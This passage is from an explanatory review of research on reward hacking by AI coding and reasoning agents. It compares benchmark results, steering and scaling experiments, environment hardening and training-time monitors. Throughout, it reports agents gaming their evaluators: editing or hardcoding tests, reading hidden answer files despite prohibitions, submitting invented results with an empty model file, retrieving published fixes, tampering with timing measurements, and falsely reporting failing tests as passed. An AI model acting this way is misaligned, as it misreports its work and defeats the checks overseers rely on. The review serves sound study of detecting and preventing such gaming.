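The average over all 13 models doubled, from 4.6% to 9.2%. The largest increases in percentage points were in models that already gamed often, but some that rarely gamed had much larger proportional increases. Thaman interprets this to mean that training has taught models such as Claude to avoid exploits below a threshold of complexity, and that they begin to use them above it. But two levels of difficulty are too few to tell a threshold from a gradual rise, and the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be statistically significant on their own.

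A model's training seems to affect its exploit rate more than the difficulty of the task does. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training on text, but developers then trained V3 mainly on examples of good responses and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. On the standard tasks, R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.3 percentage points higher than V3's, and the gap was similar in all four task families. On the harder variants, the exploit rate rose by only 3.3 points for V3 and 8.4 for R1-Zero.

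This fits the claim that outcome-based training strengthens gaming, but it does not show that reinforcement learning is the cause, because the two models differ in all of their later training. The examples V3 was trained on may have suppressed a tendency that R1-Zero kept. Thaman finds the same pattern at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, where models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed more. The Anthropic comparison depends on classifying the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet as more of a reasoning model than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

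In another part of the benchmark, agents had to complete several steps in order. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to agents no longer being able to check their own work. In the first four steps of each family, an agent can test its output, for example by counting records. From step 5, the grader uses data or measurements that the agent cannot see, so the agent cannot tell whether honest work has succeeded, and an exploit may look safer.

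Hidden checks should also make it harder to earn the score with an exploit. But once training is over, the risk of failing a check can change a model's behavior only if the model expects the check, and these agents' general instructions did not mention monitoring.

Chain length could still explain some or all of the jump. Thaman also built chains from small exercises, such as checking dates or comparing version numbers, and reports the same general trend at lower rates (2.3% at length five, against 8.1% for the main tasks). These exercises are not divided into four checkable steps and two hidden ones, as the main tasks are. A short chain with a hidden check at the start would separate the two explanations. The sample is also small, with five chains for each of 13 models at each length, so 8.1% is only about five chains.

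### How hardening the environment changes the result

Thaman also made the exploits harder to use while keeping the tasks the same. Four changes together reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. This is good evidence that the agents had often used exploits on tasks that they, or similar agents, could do honestly.

Each change also lowered the rate on its own. Protecting the grader's files and rejecting malformed answers brought it to 3.8%. Removing files that agents did not need brought it to 4.1%, checking intermediate steps to 4.4%, and randomising file names or adding a code that had to pass through each step to 5.2%. If the changes had worked independently, the combined rate would have been about 1.3%. The observed rate was slightly lower, at 0.8%, so the changes probably block partly different exploits.

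The benchmark tested only the exploits that current models used, and Thaman expects hardening to help less as models find subtler ones.

### What else changed between the easy and hard variants

The hard variants may change the available exploits as well as demand more honest work, although Thaman describes the exploits as unchanged. According to the appendix, the hard variants contain two to ten times as much data and allow less time and memory, but they also have more decoy files, adversarial inputs and hidden checks. The appendix's policy on file access lists decoys alongside cached answers as material an agent might misuse. The extra decoys may give agents more opportunities to cheat, or more ways to trigger the rules that detect cheating.

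Thaman attributes the jump at chain length five to agents gaming more when they cannot check their own work. If that is right, the additional hidden checks could also raise the exploit rate, even if the amount of honest work stayed the same. The agreement among 13 models does not rule this out, because they all faced the same variants, and a flaw in those variants could raise all 13 rates.

Some of the published rates also do not fit the stated sample sizes. Thaman tested each model on 10 instances of each task family and counted each of the six steps as a separate observation, which gives 60 per family. The lowest rate above zero is therefore 1 in 60, or 1.7%. Yet the reported rates for DeepSeek-V3 in the four families range from 0.4% to 0.8%, and a rate of 0.4% would require more than 200 observations.

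The appendix confirms that each family has six steps and gives no larger sample or weighting that would explain the lower rates. The overall confidence intervals fit 275 observations per model, which is the 240 separate steps plus 35 chains. Even with that sample size, DeepSeek-V3's overall rate of 0.6% cannot be a simple share, since one exploit would be 0.4% and two would be 0.7%. The hardening experiment's starting rate of 6.5% also differs from the 4.6% average in the main results, although both cover all models in the unhardened environment.

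There may be an innocent explanation, such as additional runs or an undescribed adjustment. Readers should be able to trace the figures using the logs and analysis scripts that Thaman promises to release. Until someone reproduces the figures, the direction of the large differences is more reliable than the exact percentages. Thaman also describes the examples of model reasoning as verbatim in the main text but labels them synthetic reconstructions in the appendix.

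The detection rules may also have missed some exploits. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no exploits, but the rules could still have missed exploits in up to about 7% of unflagged runs, which is higher than most of the exploit rates on the standard tasks.

### Whether reading a file counts as gaming

In the log task, o3 produced the correct list, and a user who only wanted the list might be pleased that the agent got it faster. Copying the index is an exploit only if the intended outcome includes searching the log, or if the task is meant to test whether the agent can do the search. But one run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero clearly gamed its evaluator. It was supposed to train and evaluate a statistical model, but it found that the checker never opened the model file. It invented plausible results and submitted an empty file.

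TextArena has the same ambiguity. Its standard prompts tell the agent that it has access to the user's files and that opening them does not use up a turn, but they do not forbid reading the answer. Roth and colleagues left this open on purpose because real instructions rarely list everything an agent must not do. They acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. Explicitly forbidding hacks in the prompt reduced the hack rate for every model without eliminating it.

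A follow-up shows how much depends on the instructions. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, placed the reference solution and the tests in a folder called "admin" in 89 realistic programming and system-administration tasks. They counted any access to those files as a hack and tried five versions of the prompt, with these hack rates:

| Model | No warning | Avoid an unspecified vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Do not access solutions or tests | Do not read the admin folder |
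|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the five models, a clear prohibition removed nearly all of the behaviour that the benchmark counts as hacking. The paper says that a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note explains only what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them.

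Other cases are harder to excuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied a file from the folder even though the prompt prohibited reading anything there. GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts, then reasoned that the prohibition covered reading them but perhaps not running them.

The follow-up also found more hacking on harder tasks when the prompt warned of an unspecified vulnerability, so the link between difficulty and gaming does not depend on leaving out a warning. But *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* sorts existing tasks by how long models took to solve them honestly, rather than making the same task harder. Its 22 hard tasks, which include some that no model solved, may differ from the 40 easy ones in other ways, such as how much of the file system an agent needs to explore.

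### Whether models game because they are failing

In the terminal tasks, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run. Many of these agents probably came across the folder while first exploring the environment and used what they found, rather than turning to an exploit as a last resort after trying honestly and failing.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, found better evidence that Qwen3.6-27B games tests as a last resort. They used coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task, so no honest solution can pass. To measure how badly a task seemed to be going, they had the model write short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly. They used the difference in its activations between the two cases to define a direction they call "task badness". This measure rose as reported failures accumulated. It also rose over the ten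 turns before the model first edited a test, but hardly changed in runs where the model never edited one.

The researchers then altered this internal state directly. Subtracting a moderate amount of task badness reduced cheating on one task from 97% of runs to 39%. Adding the same amount on another task raised cheating from 41% to 87%. The tasks and exploits had not changed, so how the model represented its situation must have affected its choice. With task badness reduced, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much brought cheating to zero, but did so because the model often reported that failing tests had passed.

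The signal makes cheating more likely but does not determine it. In 73% of the runs without cheating, task badness reached the level at which other runs cheated. The pattern differed in GPT-OSS-20B, where the signal was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated. On another benchmark, CheatBench, most of the Gemma runs that cheated did so after at most one rejection. Repeated failure is therefore one way difficulty can lead to gaming, but a model that finds an easy exploit early may use it without failing first.

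### Changing the difficulty during training

Ought's argument is about what optimisation strengthens, so the most direct test would be to train the same model against the same evaluator on easy and hard tasks. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) did this with a small language model and mathematics problems. Another language model judged each answer by comparing it with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense. One marked a lone opening brace correct on 63% of problems, and the words "Thought process:" correct on 61%.

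The researchers sorted the problems by how often the original model could solve them. It succeeded on 16.6% of attempts at the hard problems and 76.1% of attempts at the easy ones. They ran 12 pairs of training runs, using four judges and three starting versions of the model. The two runs in each pair differed only in the difficulty of the problems. In seven pairs, the model learned to exploit the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. In the other five, neither run produced an exploit that took hold, and three of those five used a judge that almost never accepted nonsense.

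The training algorithm helps explain the result. GRPO reinforces a rewarded attempt more strongly when few other attempts at the same problem earn a reward, and on hard problems an accepted exploit is often the only attempt that does. Lyu and colleagues estimate that accepted exploits received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on hard problems as on easy ones.

They also tested what makes an exploit easy for training to find. They multiplied how often the model produced each kind of nonsense by how often the judge accepted it, which gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step. In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the first to do so had the highest expected number. In only six of them was it also the exploit that the judge accepted most often. Training therefore finds an exploit easily when the model already produces it and the judge accepts it, which matches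 the mix of rewarded attempts described earlier.

Task difficulty and ease of exploitation interact. On hard problems, an exploit took hold with as few as 1.9 expected rewards per step, while on easy problems exploits with as many as 9.4 did not. The judge also mattered when difficulty was held fixed. With the judge that accepted the brace on 63% of problems, an exploit took hold in all three hard runs. The model that judge was made from accepted the brace on only 13%, and an exploit took hold in one of three runs, even though it was the less accurate judge overall.

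The researchers added examples of these exploits to the model's earlier training because the original model produced nonsense of the relevant kinds in only 19 of 174,760 answers. In three runs without those examples, no exploit took hold within 300 steps, even on hard problems with the most vulnerable judge. Harder problems made an exploit more rewarding once the model had begun to produce it, but did not lead this small model to discover one.

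## Do more capable models game more or less?

The small model that Lyu and colleagues trained rarely produced an exploit until they gave it examples. A more capable model might have found one unaided, but it would also have solved more of the hard problems honestly. The effect of capability on gaming therefore depends on whether it helps models find exploits more than it helps them solve problems honestly, and on whether developers set harder tasks as their systems improve.

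### A simple model of capability

Let *k* be a system's capability, and let the cost of a route be the average number of attempts it takes to earn the score that way. Suppose honest work costs *D*/*k*ᵃ and gaming costs *E*/*k*ᵇ. Here *D* is the difficulty of the task, *E* is the robustness of the evaluator, and *a* and *b* determine how quickly greater capability lowers each cost. The cost of gaming relative to honest work is then

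(*E*/*D*) × *k*ᵃ⁻ᵇ.

On a fixed task, this rises with capability if *a* is larger than *b* and falls if *b* is larger. Theory alone doesn't say which is larger. Take *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, so that capability helps honest work more, and start with a system for which both routes cost 8 attempts:

| | Honest cost | Cost of gaming | Relative cost of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system and task (*k* = 1, *D* = 8, *E* = 8) | 8 | 8 | 1 |
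| Four times the capability, same task | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Four times the capability, task four times as hard | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| The same, with *E* doubled | 8 | 8 | 1 |

A fourfold rise in capability doubles the ratio of the effort needed to game a task to the effort needed to do it as intended. If developers also assign tasks four times as hard, the ratio halves, and they have to double *E* to offset the drop.

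Developers often give better systems harder work. If they raise *D* just enough to keep the honest cost constant, gaming becomes relatively cheaper whenever *b* is above zero, however large *a* is. To prevent this, *E* has to grow in proportion to *k*ᵇ.

The formula also needs a capability threshold, below which a system won't find the exploit at all. Suppose *E* is a fifth of *D*, the exponents are as before, and the threshold is *k* = 4. On a fixed task, gaming is impossible below 4, takes less effort than honest work from 4 to 25, and takes more above 25. Researchers who tested systems between 1 and 16 would see gaming appear as capability rose, while those who tested systems between 9 and 36 on the same task would see honest work become the easier route.

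The 2025 post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* similarly predicts that the rate of difficult exploits will jump once models are capable of them, but leaves open what will happen as models improve further. Wang and Huang conjecture a different threshold, the capability level at which gaming becomes worthwhile rather than the level at which the agent can first find an exploit. They show in a partial analysis that such a threshold exists, but not that the net benefit of gaming keeps rising with capability, so gaming could stop being worthwhile at a higher level.

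### Early experiments with larger agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings (traffic control, Covid policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid). Depending on the setting, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. With five of the nine proxies, performance on the true objective fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five cases, the agents shifted abruptly to gaming the proxy at a certain size.

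In one traffic simulation, the intended outcome was short commutes and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down. Average commute time also rose, because the stopped car never reached its destination.

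The traffic simulation differs from the cost model because the exploit scored higher than the honest solution. Stopping the car produced a higher average speed than merging did, so better optimisation would not favour merging. In coding tasks, a correct program can pass every unit test, so honest work can score as high as an exploit.

Greater capability did no such harm with the other four proxies. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and so scored more points in the game, which was the true objective. Some of the harmful cases are also debatable examples of gaming. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true objective was the cost of treatment. The larger network counted as misaligned because it reduced the risk by using more insulin.

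*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not find the same pattern in language models. It compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimised against the same learned reward model. The gap between the learned reward and a more trusted "gold" score was almost the same for both sizes, and the gold score peaked after about the same amount of change from the original model. The paper described this as counterintuitive, since one might expect a larger model to over-optimise faster, but it explored the question only briefly and compared only two sizes.

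### Larger models trained on the same flawed reward

Later experiments of this kind also disagree. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained four sizes of the Qwen3-VL model to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The reward looked only at the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusing. A larger model then judged which responses were hacks:

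| Parameters | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% |

Larger models gamed the reward less, but it was still not safe to optimise. Even for the largest model, the judge rated responses from after reinforcement learning worse than those from before it in 54.9% of comparisons. Changing the reward so that it also compared keywords with a reference answer lowered the hack rate to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest.

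*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models gave better answers but did not exploit the verifier less. The authors trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using a weak verifier to decide which criteria each answer met. A separate reference panel gave the larger models higher scores. But among the criteria that the verifier newly credited during training, the share that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes.

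The amount of training matters too. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports training models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a reward model that reasons before it gives a score. The largest model reached the highest quality, but it peaked at about step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the recorded run. The paper suggests that larger models may exploit a reward model's weaknesses sooner, but it does not identify the cause. Which size looks best may therefore depend on when training stops.

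To find out what a model learns before it starts gaming, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained seven open models on programming problems with tests that could be fooled. The larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them. At intervals during training, the researchers asked one model with 14 billion parameters to assess the same set of solutions. It passed their threshold for judging whether a solution was correct at about step 27, for predicting what the tests would accept at about step 47, and for explaining how an exploit works at about step 103. Sustained gaming began at about step 164. A model can therefore learn to find exploits while developers are training it against a flawed evaluator, so the capability threshold is partly a product of training.

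Studies may disagree partly because the exploits they examine require different amounts of skill. Refusing to answer a question takes almost no skill, so the extra capability of Yao and colleagues' larger models could help mainly with honest work. In Beigi and colleagues' environment, the exploits included writing an object that compares as equal to anything and ending the program before the tests could fail. Both require a model to know how the tests work.

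### Tests of released models

Evaluations of finished products cover stronger systems, but those systems differ in training as well as capability. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made coding tasks from two existing benchmarks impossible to pass honestly. They changed one expected answer or added a test that conflicts with another, so that the tests contradicted the written specification. In the main experiments, they told agents to stop and report faulty tests, and counted any run that passed as cheating.

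When one expected answer was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks, which involve repairs to real software, but on only 2.9% of LiveCodeBench contest problems. More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, but Anthropic's models were an exception. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

In the cost model, an impossible task has an infinite *D*, so capability can only help with the exploit. *ImpossibleBench* therefore can't show whether a model would game less if it were better at solving tasks honestly. The infinite *D* also helps explain why Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that were originally easier, while other studies found more gaming on harder tasks. No honest solution could pass any of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks, so their original difficulty mainly affected how hard they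 were to exploit. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent may need to understand a complicated program before it can cheat on it.

The instructions also made a large difference. On LiveCodeBench problems with conflicting tests, changing the prompt's wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, letting agents end the run by asking for human help reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

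Gabor and colleagues mostly used problems that a model can solve honestly. *EvilGenie* contains 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, nine of which have flawed tests that reject some correct answers or violate the problem statement. The researchers ran three commercial coding agents and counted how often each hardcoded answers or altered the tests to make them easier to pass:

| Agent | Sound tests (145 problems) | Flawed tests (9 problems) |
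|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 22.2% |

The difference between the columns is large, but the rates on the flawed tests are imprecise. GPT-5's 44.4% is four problems out of nine, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 79%.

Gabor and colleagues ran ten models released over about a year and a half with the same agent software. They found no significant change in gaming over time across all ten, but among Anthropic's reasoning models, the hack rate fell as the models became more capable. The researchers warn that gaming may have moved to harder tasks rather than declined, because the benchmark is fixed and models game it less as they solve more of it. This is the difference between the second and third rows of the cost table. Thaman found some evidence of such a shift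 when models that rarely gamed the standard tasks did so more often on harder variants.

### When the answer is already online

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published in June 2026 by Naman Jain of Cursor, reported a different kind of gaming. Cursor makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer 2.5. Jain examined SWE-bench Pro, which tests agents on bugs that programmers have already fixed in public software, so an agent with internet access can sometimes look up the fix. Another AI model audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting, without seeing which had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known fix rather than worked one out. In 57% of all runs, the agent had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had searched the project's saved history for it.

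Jain then deleted the history and blocked almost all internet access, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the audited runs passed at the published rate, the model had retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 percentage points when it could no longer do so, which suggests it could have solved about three quarters of those tasks itself.

The drop in score therefore measures how much a model gains from looking up answers, not how often it does so. Jain concludes that gaming is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models, but the evidence for that trend comes from these drops. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro, but it may have looked up few answers or many that it didn't need.

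Jain also repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. In this table, the score with access restricted is the better guide to honest ability:

| Model and reasoning setting | Score with access restricted | Points gained from open access |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high) | 75.2% | 3.8 |
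| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum) | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (maximum) | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum) | 82.0% | 9.1 |

The gain rises steeply with capability among the Claude models, but not across all the models in the table. Composer 2.5 has the lowest restricted score and the second-largest gain, and on SWE-bench Pro it lost 20.7 points, more than any other model. Cursor has a commercial interest in how people rank coding models, but this result is unfavorable to its own model.

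Comparing Opus 4.8 at different reasoning settings holds training constant. Its gain from open access was 5.2 points at low, 4.0 at medium, 3.8 at high, 8.2 at extra high and 9.1 at maximum. The gain grew with more reasoning only at the two highest settings.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, which makes the 63% figure harder to interpret. When a task's tests reject correct fixes, copying the official fix may be the only reliable way to pass, much as hardcoding was for some of the flawed problems in *EvilGenie*.

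### Why the trends conflict

The choice of tasks explains part of the conflict. A fixed set of solvable problems becomes easier as models improve, so the hack rate is more likely to fall. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found that stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results, though the gaps never reached zero. The rate is more likely to rise on impossible tasks, because better models still can't solve them.

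How gaming is defined can change the result just as much. Claude Code hardcoded answers on 2.1% of the sound *EvilGenie* problems, but on another 20.7% it wrote a heuristic, such as code that searches thoroughly for small inputs and returns a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify heuristics as misaligned behaviour rather than gaming. Counting them as gaming would raise the rate to 22.8%. Zhao and colleagues' measure includes ordinary bugs, which more capable models make less often, so it could fall as capability rises even if deliberate gaming did not.

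Developers also change their training between models. *EvilGenie* and *ImpossibleBench* show newer Claude models gaming less, while Cursor's results show newer Claude models gaining more from looking up answers. These findings are compatible because they concern different exploits. Training that discourages an agent from editing or hardcoding tests may not stop it from searching the web, which is a normal part of programming.

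*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models, because these comparisons do not separate size from training, prompts, architecture and the mix of tasks. Experiments that train several sizes of one model on the same reward avoid most of these problems, but their results also conflict.

### How often models game, and how elaborately

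The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, reviewed this evidence in September 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes that more capable models game in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they do so more often. Some findings point the other way from Zhao and colleagues'. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same software.

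MIRI's position gives it a reason to present the trend as alarming, so its description of the evidence on frequency as mixed carries some weight. Its evidence on sophistication is less systematic. Rogero lists striking incidents, from a simulated boat that circled to collect points instead of finishing a race to the cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. The list shows what the most capable systems can do, but not how typical that behaviour is. The review is most useful as a guide to the original studies, which sometimes support less than its one-line summaries suggest. For example, it cites Cursor's report as evidence that more capable models generally game more, but does not mention that Composer 2.5 had one of the largest gains.

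Elaborate exploits can be rare. The 2025 post on sophisticated gaming describes METR asking o3 to make a program run faster. The model copied the output of the reference solution and later altered the time measurement so that it could record any duration. METR found attempts at gaming in only 1% to 2% of o3's runs across two sets of tasks. Rogero reports that Anthropic documented two successful and sixteen failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to work out which benchmark it was taking and decode the answers. Looking up a published bug fix is much simpler, and Opus 4.8 did it in most of the runs that Cursor audited.

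Models that cheat at similar rates can also differ in how they cheat. On SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases and Claude Opus 4.1 in 50%. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the Claude models' cheating. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases for particular tests, changed how the program compares values, and kept a record of earlier calls so that the same input could produce different answers. Each method accounted for more than 14% of their cheating. Making the tests read-only was particularly effective against Opus 4.1, but it can't prevent the other methods.

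Subtler exploits can lower the measured hack rate even if models game just as often. Zhong and colleagues used Claude models to monitor runs known to involve cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. If a model gamed in 10% of runs on both, the measured rate would be about 9% on the contest problems and 4% to 6.5% on the SWE-bench tasks.

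A model with a low hack rate may still be able to game. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was gaming in about 40% of its attempts and switched it to an accurate reward. The rate fell to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits almost as well as before. When they restored the flawed tests, the model reached a 25% hack rate in 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time.

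## Can an evaluator stay harder to subvert than the task is to do?

Beigi and colleagues' model almost stopped gaming its reward once the reward was accurate, so a lot depends on whether developers can keep evaluators accurate as tasks get harder. There is good reason to think they sometimes can, because checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. A computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but recovering them from their product may be beyond any computer. An evaluator can check a factorisation just by multiplying, even if it could never have found the factors itself, and no wrong answer will pass.

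### When checking is easier than doing

Machine-checked proof extends this advantage to difficult intellectual work. A mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Finding the proof may take years, but checking it usually takes a tiny fraction of that time. The kernel applies the same rules to hard and easy theorems, so in the payoff inequality, *p_g* stays close to zero even when *p_h* is very small.

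But the kernel checks only the formal statement, which may not match what the mathematician meant. For example, a correct formal version of "there are infinitely many primes" is "for every number *n* there is a prime larger than *n*". If the author leaves out "larger than *n*", the statement becomes "for every number *n* there is a prime", which can be proved just by giving the number 2. The language's conventions can also change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. Someone who understands the problem therefore has to read the statement. For a theorem, that is usually far less work than finding the proof, but the specification of a large program can be long and contain mistakes.

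The software around the kernel also needs protection. It has to check that the submission proves the assigned statement without adding assumptions, and ensure that the kernel's verdict reaches the score unchanged. Even a flaw that an agent rarely finds can matter, because the agent may prove a very hard theorem even more rarely, and most of the attempts that training rewards would then be exploits. Harder theorems therefore require this software to be more secure, even if the kernel is perfect. But the same software is used for every theorem, so developers can put a great deal of effort into securing it once.

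Research advice has no equivalent of a kernel. If an AI system advises a laboratory to drop one project in favour of another, the results may take years to arrive, and nobody will see what the abandoned project would have produced. A reviewer judging the advice today must know the field about as well as the adviser and repeat much of the reasoning.

Code quality lies somewhere in between. Tests can show that a repair works, but *The Verification Horizon* points out that a workaround that hides the symptom can pass the same tests as a repair that removes the cause. Telling them apart requires understanding the program, which is often most of the work of repairing it.

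AI verifiers can be poor even at identifying which repairs work. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), the coding model MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.47% of the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A perfect checker choosing among three attempts at each task would have raised this to 82.20%. An AI verifier raised it to only 75.85%, at 3.5 times the cost of working without one. That gain of 0.4 points, out of a possible 6.7, is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The verifier helped a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, more, raising its score from 72.60% to 74.30% at about four times the cost.

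### Answers selected for high scores

An evaluator can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail on answers that a search or a training run has selected for their high scores. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and that both follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers then scores about 4.6 on average, but its true quality averages only about 2.3. The other 2.3 is error, because selection favours answers that the evaluator overrates.

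The selected answer in this example is still far better than average. That can change if a few of the evaluator's errors are very large, because a long enough search will find one of those errors instead of a good answer.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As they optimised against a separate, learned reward model, the gold score rose at first and then fell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this happened both when they trained the model producing the answers and when they only picked the best of several answers.

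For reinforcement learning, they described the gold score with the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

Here *d* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence), and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model's size and training data. The derivative, *α* − *β* log *d* − *β*, is zero at the peak, where *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1). All of the improvement is gone by *d* = e^(*α*/*β*), about 2.7 times as far. If a better reward model raises *α*/*β* from 3 to 4, the peak moves from *d* = 7.4 to *d* = 20. A modest improvement in the evaluator can thus allow much more optimisation, but for any *β* above zero the formula still has a peak, beyond which further optimisation makes the result worse.

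*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The formula fitted the results, but a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports the general shape more than the exact formula. In their survey, Wang and colleagues report that over-optimisation can begin before training has completed one pass through the data.

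It is less clear how much preference data it takes to move the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but did not find an explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore can't use their results to estimate how many human judgements it would take to make a given amount of optimisation safe.

### Coding agents and the published fix

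The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, describes a similar problem with unit tests. The team used reinforcement learning on repairs taken from public software, where the original fix is often online, as it was in Jain's tests. The developers removed the later project history and the links to the online copy, but the agents, as they became more capable, began trying to restore the links or download the history by other means.

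Agents need internet access to install software and read documentation, so the team left it on and blocked commands that combined a link to a code repository with a tool for fetching data. The blocker told the agent that the action was prohibited. In training runs without the blocker, the agent learned to retrieve the known fix. In runs with it, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks. The team inspected runs by hand and concluded that the blocker had "effectively eliminated" gaming, but published no hack rates. Readers can't infer those rates from the report's test-score curves, because a retrieved fix passes the tests just as one the agent wrote itself does.

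*The Verification Horizon*, which the team published three months later, gives hack rates for a different model, Qwen-Turbo. Tampering with the tests did not help in the team's hardened environments, but retrieving an existing solution did. Runs that did so passed 72.34% of the time, about 12 percentage points above the average for all runs.

The team therefore added a monitor that checked the record of each training run and reduced the reward when the agent had used information in a suspicious way. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer searched recent runs for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table compares models trained with and without the monitor. A pass is "flagged" if it triggered the monitor and "clean" otherwise.

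| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, with monitor | Flagged passes, no monitor | Flagged passes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

The ordinary pass rate, which counts both clean and flagged passes, was 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. A developer who looked only at the test results would have preferred the unmonitored model, although it had a third fewer clean passes.

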